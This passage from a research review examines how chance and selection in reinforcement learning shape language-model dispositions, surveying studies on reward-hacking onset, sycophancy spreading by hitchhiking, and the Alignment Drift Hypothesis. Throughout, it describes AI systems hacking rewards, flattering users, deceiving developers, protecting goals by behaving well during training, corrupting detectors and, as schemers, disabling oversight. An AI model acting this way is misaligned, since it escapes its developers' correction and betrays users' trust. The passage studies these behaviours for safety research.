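Earlier work had found that a prompt describing reward hacking as acceptable could stop misalignment from spreading during training. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) used more runs to test a possible remedy that put this idea into about 56,000 synthetic documents instead of a prompt. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on the documents, then used reinforcement learning on coding tasks where hacking was possible.

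The documents made the model speak more favourably of reward hacking but did not prevent misalignment. On a combined misalignment score from 0 to 1, all four runs with the documents scored higher (0.37 to 0.55) than all five runs without them (0.25 to 0.36). Of the 126 ways to divide nine runs into groups of four and five, this one gives the largest difference, so the p-value is 1/126, or 0.008.

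This test treats each run as one data point. The error bars in the study's main figure pool test samples from all the runs in a group, which, as Jose and Stastny point out, can make the uncertainty look too small. The conclusion here is the same either way, because the difference between the groups is large compared with the variation within them.

All ten components of the combined score, including unprompted deception of users, were higher on average in the runs with the documents. But the combined score cannot show how much deception alone varies from run to run.

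### Predicting when reward hacking takes over

The range of likely outcomes may be predictable even if individual runs vary. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) tried to predict the onset of reward hacking, which they defined as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled responses are hacks. They collected 325 reinforcement learning runs on programming problems, covering 33 combinations of model, problem order and training settings. Repeated runs with the same settings had different onsets.

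SimHack is a simple simulation of training. For each problem, it stores the probabilities that a response will be correct, a hack or something else. At each step, it draws a set of responses according to these probabilities, much as the Wright–Fisher model draws parents. It then changes the log-odds of each behaviour on that problem and on others, by amounts estimated from earlier runs.

Deng and colleagues fitted the SimHack simulation to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion weights, then used it to predict the onset for a model with 4 billion weights under eight new combinations of settings. They did ten real runs with each combination and repeatedly split them into two groups of five. SimHack predicted the median onset of one group with an error of 11.3%, compared with 23.5% when the other group's median was used as the prediction. SimHack also ranked the eight combinations more accurately,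 with a rank correlation of 0.85 compared with 0.67. The real runs were less accurate because the median of only five varies a lot by chance, whereas SimHack could generate 100 simulated runs for each combination.

The reward is stronger evidence for selection than a predictable distribution, which drift can also produce, as Kimura's formula shows. A successful hack earned 3.5 points, the same as a correct solution, while a program that ran but failed the tests earned 0.5. Selection therefore strongly favoured hacking over failure, and chance affected how soon hacking took over.

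Selection did not favour hacking over correct solutions, so its effect depended on how often the model could solve the problems honestly. This may explain why hacking took over earlier when training moved from easy problems to hard ones than under many other orderings. Correct solutions were then rare late in training, and hacks had less competition. Deng and colleagues used SimHack to choose four better orderings, and in real runs the onset of hacking came 97% later on average than with four standard orderings.

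The initial rate of hacking was a poor predictor of when the onset would occur, since some models that hacked more at the start took longer to reach it. Generating more responses per problem could make the onset earlier, probably because training was more likely to sample and reward a rare hack. These results are for hacks with a large advantage over failed attempts. If the advantage were much smaller, chance would affect the outcome more, and even an accurate simulation could give only the probability that a particular run would end in hacking.

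## Whether chance can fix or remove a weakly rewarded disposition

For chance to decide whether a finished model has a disposition that barely affects the reward, four premises must hold:

- The disposition is nearly neutral during training.
- Noise changes its strength noticeably.
- Some of these changes are hard to reverse.
- Training ends before selection corrects them.

Chance might establish an unwanted disposition, such as agreeing with users who are wrong, or remove a wanted one, such as admitting uncertainty. The premises are not equally plausible in the two cases.

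### Which dispositions are nearly neutral

In the log-odds model of reinforcement learning, selection and chance have equal effects when the reward advantage is

s = σ/√(N p(1 − p)),

where N is the number of sampled responses in which the behaviour could have appeared, p is its probability and σ is the standard deviation of the reward. A behaviour with a smaller advantage is nearly neutral. The table assumes that σ is 0.5 and that p stays roughly constant.

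| Relevant responses | Threshold when p is 50% | Threshold when p is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 160 | 0.08 | 0.4 |
| 16,000 | 0.008 | 0.04 |
| 1 million | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| 100 million | 0.0001 | 0.0005 |

The last row is realistic for a large developer. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that the company sampled more than 100 million responses in four weeks of reinforcement learning. For a general habit that could appear in any of those responses, even a tiny difference in reward would outweigh drift. But if a disposition matters in only one response in a million, the same training run contains about 100 relevant responses, and an advantage of 0.1 is still nearly neutral at even odds.

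Agreeing with mistaken users is seldom neutral when they often raise the subject they are mistaken about. Raters who like agreement reward it, and an automatic checker that has the right answer penalises it. A willingness to deceive people only when they cannot check is more likely to be neutral, because training may contain no situations where they cannot check.

Admitting uncertainty may not be neutral either. If a checker gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, a guess sometimes earns 1 but "I don't know" never does. Selection would then remove the admission in nearly every run. Chance has more influence if the model states its doubts alongside an answer and the checker scores only the answer.

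### How far noise moves a disposition

Noise must also move the disposition far enough to matter. In the earlier illustration, with 16 responses per step for 1,000 steps, chance typically changes the log-odds of a behaviour at 50% by about 2, which takes the behaviour to 88% or 12%. If the behaviour starts at 1%, the typical change is only 0.4, which takes it to 1.5% or 0.7%. A behaviour at 99% is equally stable. Direct sampling noise therefore mostly affects dispositions that the model shows sometimes, rather than almost never or almost always.

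Noise also has less effect on a disposition that few prompts bear on. If only one prompt in 100 is relevant, the typical change from even odds falls from 2 to 0.2. This considerably weakens the argument for chance, because the dispositions that selection affects least are also the ones that direct noise moves least. Larger random changes would have to come from training on other tasks that use the same weights. Such side effects can be large. Mao and colleagues found that random rewards changed mathematics scores even though the training prompts contained no actual problem.

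A further objection is that undirected noise can change which of a model's existing dispositions prevails, but will rarely build a complicated new one. Suppose a scheme for deceiving developers requires 20 separate changes to the network, none of which affects the reward, and each has an even chance of going in the required direction. All 20 will do so in about one run in a million. Evolution builds complicated organs because selection preserves the intermediate steps, which drift alone does not do.

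This objection is strong when a disposition has to be built from nothing, but weaker for language models, which learn from human text how flatterers and liars behave. Noise then only has to change how readily the model flatters or lies. The objection is also weaker when the concern is losing a wanted disposition, since damage to one necessary part can be enough. If a disposition needs all of 20 parts and each has an independent 1% chance of failing, at least one fails in about 18% of runs. Networks often have several parts that do the same job, so the real risk could be much lower.

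### Which changes are hard to reverse

A random change can persist because noise has shrunk a component of the network almost to zero, or because the policy has stopped sampling a behaviour. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026), a study of how reinforcement learning narrows a model's strategies, gives an update equation in which the systematic change in a response's probability is proportional to that probability. A strategy that has become rare therefore gets only small systematic updates, however well it performs.

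A trait can also outlast the model in which it arose. Developers often train new models on responses written by older ones, known as teachers. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied traits that a version of Google's Gemini had and other models lacked, including confusion about the date and a readiness to blackmail in a contrived test. For each of these two traits, dropping certain small sets of training prompts did not remove the trait, but having another teacher write the responses to those prompts did. Filtering out bad examples may therefore fail to remove an inherited trait. Engels and Nanda did not show that either trait first arose by chance.

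Visible habits are easier to correct. Reflection trained a model on tasks where it sometimes had to ask the user for missing information, and the model began to ask needless questions in ordinary conversations. The habit was frequent and people had noticed it, so the company could correct it by adding two automatic graders. One penalised unnecessary content, such as follow-up questions, and the other penalised withholding content, such as by asking for clarification instead of answering. The habit then became less common.

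Whether training ends too soon depends on the same two conditions. A developer who notices an accident can train for longer or change the reward. If nobody notices, only the existing reward can correct it, and that reward is weak by assumption. The four premises are therefore most plausible together for a disposition that the model already shows sometimes, that matters in situations training rarely includes, and that ordinary tests miss.

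### Hitchhiking

An unrewarded disposition can also spread because it tends to accompany something that training rewards. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, track this with the Price equation. Let s be a response's score for some trait, and let ω be its probability after a training step divided by its probability before. If the step does not alter the scores themselves, the average level T of the trait changes by

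ΔT = Cov(ω, s).

Suppose 20% of a model's responses are flattering. If a training step makes each flattering response 1.1 times as likely and every other response 0.975 times as likely, the flattering share rises to 22%. The covariance between whether a response is flattering and the factor by which its probability changes is 0.02, which equals the increase in the share.

Soubki and colleagues call this covariance "selection", but ω contains everything that happened in the step, including luck. Even if rewards were random, the covariance would differ from zero in any one run. They define a trait as hitchhiking if its average covariance over training is not zero, which also counts traits that changed only by drift. Only repeated runs can separate selection from drift.

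Soubki and colleagues ran a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions per prompt, in which they rewarded only the quality of an action. A trait more common among good actions spread, and one more common among bad actions declined. They also trained a small language model on mathematics and tracked 15 features, which are recurring patterns of activity inside the network. Over 20 steps, features that accompanied correct answers at the start generally became stronger, and those that accompanied wrong answers became weaker. Five control features with no initial connection to the reward stayed close to their starting levels overall, which suggests that drift was weak over this short period.

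Their main experiment concerned sycophancy. They trained a model with half a billion weights on arithmetic questions with four possible answers, and added a hint from "another person". The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. They then tested whether the model would change its answer to match a wrong hint. They ran each condition with three seeds.

| Share of training hints that were correct | Runs that ended up following almost every wrong hint |
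|---|---|
| No hints, 10% or 25% | 0 of 9 |
| 50% | 1 of 3 |
| 75% | 2 of 3 |
| 90% | 2 of 3 |

Selection explains why sycophancy appeared only in the lower rows. A guess among four answers is right 25% of the time, so a model that cannot yet do the arithmetic gains by following hints that are right more often. Once it can do the arithmetic, following the hints lowers its reward. The winning strategy differed between seeds, but the seed also changed the training questions. Four of the six runs in the last two rows were sycophantic, which is consistent with a true proportion anywhere from 22% to 96%.

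The winning strategy can also become hard to correct. Each step used eight responses to each of 16 questions. If all eight follow the hint, they earn the same reward, so the model learns nothing from that question. Suppose the hints are 75% correct and the model follows them in 99.9% of its responses. A response that ignores a wrong hint then appears only about three times in the 100-step run, and it helps only if its own answer is right.

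This is good evidence that chance can help establish an unwanted disposition, but the disposition was far from neutral because following the hints had a large advantage early in training. Similarly, competing mutations can all be useful even when the one that spreads first does so by chance.

Researchers are also trying to measure such pressures in larger training programmes. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. A developer who knew which pressure produced a trait could change that pressure directly, whereas repeating the run would help only if the trait came from drift.

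### Models that reason about their own training

A model might also influence which of its dispositions survive. Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, found that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons, without being asked, that training may reinforce what it does now, and sometimes takes this into account when deciding how to act. It appeared to protect goals it believed its developers intended, but the same reasoning could protect bad goals.

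A model with an unwanted goal could behave well during training to keep training from changing that goal. If chance had established the goal, this reasoning could then make it hard to reverse. This process differs from both drift and ordinary hitchhiking because the model's choice of action creates the connection between the disposition and the reward.

Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the reasoning grew out of elaborate speculation about tests and rewards during reinforcement learning. OpenAI also observed elaborate reasoning of this kind by the end of capabilities-focused training. This does not mean that all reinforcement learning makes models care about reward. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated a test in which earlier researchers had found more reward-seeking after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect in Olmo 3.

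### The Alignment Drift Hypothesis

In *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal explore a more sweeping claim, their Alignment Drift Hypothesis, without endorsing it. The hypothesis is that an AI system that starts out aligned, meaning that it behaves as its developers specified, will generally become misaligned after enough modifications, even if the developers keep selecting for alignment with fixed, unreliable tests.

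They compare an aligned system to a warm pot in a cold room. Heat concentrated in a pot is an unusual arrangement, and random motion spreads it out. Similarly, random changes might move a system from the few arrangements that are aligned to the many that are not. A burner can keep the pot warm until the gas runs out. Selection with a fixed test might also stop keeping the system aligned, because training eventually produces systems that pass the test without meeting its purpose.

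Clymer and colleagues raise a serious objection to their own argument. A misaligned system that passes every test is also an unusual arrangement, so the same reasoning would predict that it drifts towards alignment. The hypothesis needs some asymmetry between the two. They suggest one that rests on three claims about weight space:

- Covertly misaligned models with a competitive loss occupy a much larger region than aligned models.
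- Paths of low loss connect the two kinds of region.
- After many training steps, a network is more likely to be in a larger region, wherever it started.

They knew of no tests of these claims. The claim about size is the least certain, because it requires counting possible goals, and nobody has found a way to do that. Connected surfaces of equally good solutions exist in networks with more weights than training examples, but nobody has shown that such a surface joins an aligned model to a covertly misaligned one. The experiments with label noise showed that noise can also favour wide valleys, but the movement towards them is slow, and a single wide valley is different from many separate regions with a large total area.

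#### A population of agents

Their first toy model simulates 10,000 agents that all start aligned. Each agent has its own probability of becoming misaligned at each step. The simulation replaces detectable misaligned agents with aligned agents whose properties come from the current population.

Alignment declined at a slowing rate. The least stable agents change first, so most of those still unchanged after 100 steps take more than 100 steps to change. The rate of change at step t is roughly proportional to 1/t, so the total change grows roughly with the logarithm of t. Alignment therefore falls about as much between steps 100 and 200 as between steps 1,000 and 2,000. The speed of the decline depended heavily on how many agents were very stable at the start.

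In this model, the change from aligned to misaligned corresponds to mutation, and the removal of detectable agents corresponds to selection. Genetic drift has little effect in a population of 10,000. The model assumes that misaligned agents never become aligned, so the long-run decline in alignment results partly from this assumption.

#### A model with four parameters

The second toy model uses gradient descent on four numbers: capability, alignment, and the bias and variability of a misalignment detector. The loss is

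−(capability + detector reading + occasional penalty).

The reading, which cannot exceed 1, is the sum of alignment and detector bias, multiplied by a random factor that averages 1. The penalty appears at random steps and slightly punishes alignment.

The limit on the reading causes training to corrupt the detector. Suppose alignment is perfect and the random factor has a standard deviation of 0.1. With no bias, the average reading is 0.96, because readings above 1 count only as 1. A bias of 0.2 raises the average to 0.998. Training therefore increases the bias even when nothing pushes against alignment. The detector then overstates alignment, so alignment can fall without much effect on the loss.

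Yet alignment falls because of the penalty, which comes at random times but always pushes in the same direction. Clymer and colleagues compare drift to a tiny term in the loss that rewards misalignment, which counts as selection in this report. Undirected noise would push alignment up as often as down. When they kept the penalty and removed the detector's noise, alignment still declined, because each correction also made the detector a little less reliable. When they penalized corrupting the detector heavily enough, the model stayed aligned.

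#### Their verdict

Clymer and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is probably false for current AI agents. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was not trained to be harmless or honest, but its written reasoning appeared mostly benign. Most of the misalignment they had seen resembled characters from the pretraining data or behaviour that reinforcement learning had rewarded. This also fits the view that noise rarely produces a complex disposition.

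One paper reports a small test in which Llama-3-70B-instruct was trained on ordinary instructions that neither favoured nor opposed alignment, then given scenarios where it could break the law to preserve itself. The model changed little. In a similar test, GPT-4o-mini became more misaligned and then less so. Other research cited in the paper found that harmless training data can weaken safety training, so there is more evidence for losing a wanted disposition than for acquiring a coherent harmful goal. The paper also warns that more capable systems might behave differently.

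### The behavioural selection model

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) divides a model's decision-making into cognitive patterns, which are computations that affect its actions. A pattern's influence is how much it changes the probabilities of those actions, which one could estimate by disabling the pattern and measuring the change. Selection increases a pattern's influence if the pattern leads to actions that cause training to strengthen it.

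To predict which patterns will win, Mallen and Shlegeris draw a diagram of causes and effects. A coding agent's actions affect how many tests its program passes and what score a reward model gives it. These determine the reward, and the reward determines which patterns still have influence when people use the agent. They describe three kinds of motivation that could produce the highest reward:

- Fitness-seekers pursue the reward itself, or continued influence.
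- Schemers pursue a long-term goal, such as power, and seek influence as a means to it.
- Kludges combine many narrower motives, such as passing tests and pleasing the reward model.

In the ideal case, all three produce the same behaviour in training and so earn the same reward. This makes them neutral relative to each other, even though each has a large advantage over incompetence. They could still act very differently after deployment. For example, a schemer might try to disable oversight, while a kludge might behave much as it did in training.

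Chance can enter this model in three places. One is what Mallen and Shlegeris call implicit priors, meaning everything apart from reward that makes a motivation more or less likely. Pretraining makes some motives familiar, and simple motives may be easier to represent. A preference for simplicity would act in every run, so it is a bias rather than drift. But the base model comes from a single pretraining run, and in Chang and colleagues' study of 150 models, the pretraining seed had a lasting effect on which jailbreaks worked.

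Incomplete optimisation also lets chance affect which behaviours a model learns. Training stops before it finds the behaviour with the highest possible reward, and many current models probably never try some kinds of reward hacking that would have earned reward. Whether a model tries a rare hack before training ends depends partly on luck.

The last is path dependence, where the effect of each update depends on what the model has already learned. Mallen and Shlegeris give the example of a model that tries a reward hack early, gets caught a few times and stops, so it never finds a subtler hack that would have earned more reward. If it had found the subtler hack first, the same training could have made it reward hack habitually. They accept that their account of training would be of little use if such histories usually determine the outcome.

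In 2026, Mallen added that the model leaves out reflection, which might be the main cause of AI motivations. An AI that thinks about its own goals could revise them, and AIs that share memories could pass ideas to one another. Such changes might continue after training. They could also start by chance, but a theory of gradient noise would not predict their results.

### How developers select among checkpoints and runs

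Developers add another round of selection when they compare several models and keep one. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that lineages of whole models can, under certain conditions, follow the Wright–Fisher equations, although this does not show that training within a single run does. The populations are tiny, and a developer who keeps one candidate out of five passes on to later versions all the traits that candidate acquired by chance.

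This selection acts on what the developer measures. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of eight runs is on average 1.4 standard deviations above the mean. An unmeasured trait then shifts on average by 1.4r standard deviations, where r is its correlation with the score across runs. If r is zero, the choice has no average effect on the trait, and its value in the chosen run is due to chance. If r is 0.5, hitchhiking among runs shifts the trait by 0.7 standard deviations.

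Some safety traits seem to improve together. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents search for training methods that raised scores on safety benchmarks for ten problems, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also improved results on a benchmark the agents had not used and in longer simulated conversations, and they worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. A method that works on other models is unlikely to owe its success to one lucky run. However, the extra tests still measured the kind of failure the agents had been trying to fix.

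Developers can also mistake luck for a better method. Reflection compared models by resampling the test tasks 10,000 times to measure how much the difference in their scores varied. The company notes that these margins of error leave out variation between training runs.

Mallen and Shlegeris worry most about models that behave well in order to pass inspection. If 20% of runs produce a model with visible problems and 1% produce a model with hidden ones, rejecting the visible cases raises the share of hidden cases among the rest to only 1.25%. The danger is greater if developers instead keep training a model until it passes, because that training can teach it to do well on the tests without removing the problem.

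### Remedies

In the log-odds model, the better-rewarded of two behaviours becomes more likely to displace the other as κ = sG/(ησ²) rises. Doubling the reward advantage s, doubling the number of responses per step G or halving the learning rate η would each double κ. These changes differ in the resources they require and in how much evidence supports them.

Larger batches make each update less noisy, but developers often raise the learning rate along with the batch size, and κ stays the same if both double. Li, Wang and colleagues found that updates can be mostly noise even with large batches. Large batches should also protect weak components from collapse, but changing the batch size had an irregular effect on the image classifiers that Chen, Kunin and colleagues studied. None of these experiments measured a safety-relevant disposition.

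Sampling more responses per prompt makes rare behaviour more likely to appear during training. If a behaviour occurs in 1% of responses, it appears at least once in 15% of groups of 16 and 47% of groups of 64. Larger groups therefore help to find rare wanted behaviour and penalise rare unwanted behaviour. They also make reward hacks easier to find, and in Deng and colleagues' simulations these hacks could then take over sooner. When Mao and colleagues used random rewards, sampling eight responses per question instead of four did not consistently reduce large accidental gains.

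Chung and colleagues' two-action experiment provides direct evidence for lower learning rates, though in a very simple task. Fewer runs settled on the worse action when the learning rate was lower. A lower rate also slows selection, so a developer may need many more steps to teach the model anything, and it keeps existing dispositions in place whether they are good or bad.

Rewarding the wanted trait, or penalising the unwanted one, has the best support from experiments on language models. Besides Reflection's success with needless questions, OpenAI reported broad improvements from rewarding traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios. Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced the main results on GPT-OSS-20B in *Beneficial Trait RL*. They trained the model for 100 steps with 16 responses to each of 32 prompts. It improved on unfamiliar subjects and became more resistant to prompts that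 asked it to play a harmful character. Results on other models were much weaker, perhaps because the training data were not good enough for them or because newer models had less room to improve.

Another option is to make the reward more frequent instead of larger. If the share of relevant prompts rises from one in 10,000 to one in 100, the smallest advantage that outweighs drift falls to a tenth of its previous value. Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty for an unwanted trait from the main reward, but they did not test this. Any such reward depends on recognising the trait, and if the grader detects only the obvious cases, the penalty may favour subtler ones.

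Weight averaging combines several checkpoints or runs into one model. If their random deviations are independent and the networks lie in the same valley of the loss, averaging four of them halves the typical deviation. Averaging networks from different valleys can produce a model that performs badly, so the method suits models fine-tuned from the same base better than separate pretraining runs. Dang and colleagues used weight averaging to improve reasoning, which is encouraging but only weak evidence about its effect on honesty or refusals. Averaging also keeps any flaw that all the networks share, including one inherited from their base model.

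Repeating a training run can reveal drift, though it does not reduce drift within each run. If a behaviour arises by chance in 10% of runs, a developer needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and if it arises in 1%, the developer needs 299. The developer's tests must also be able to detect the behaviour. Few developers can afford to repeat pretraining even a few times, so most would repeat only the later stages. In Chang and colleagues' study, models differed in which jailbreaks worked on them, and repeating only the later stages would have missed most of this variation because it came from pretraining.
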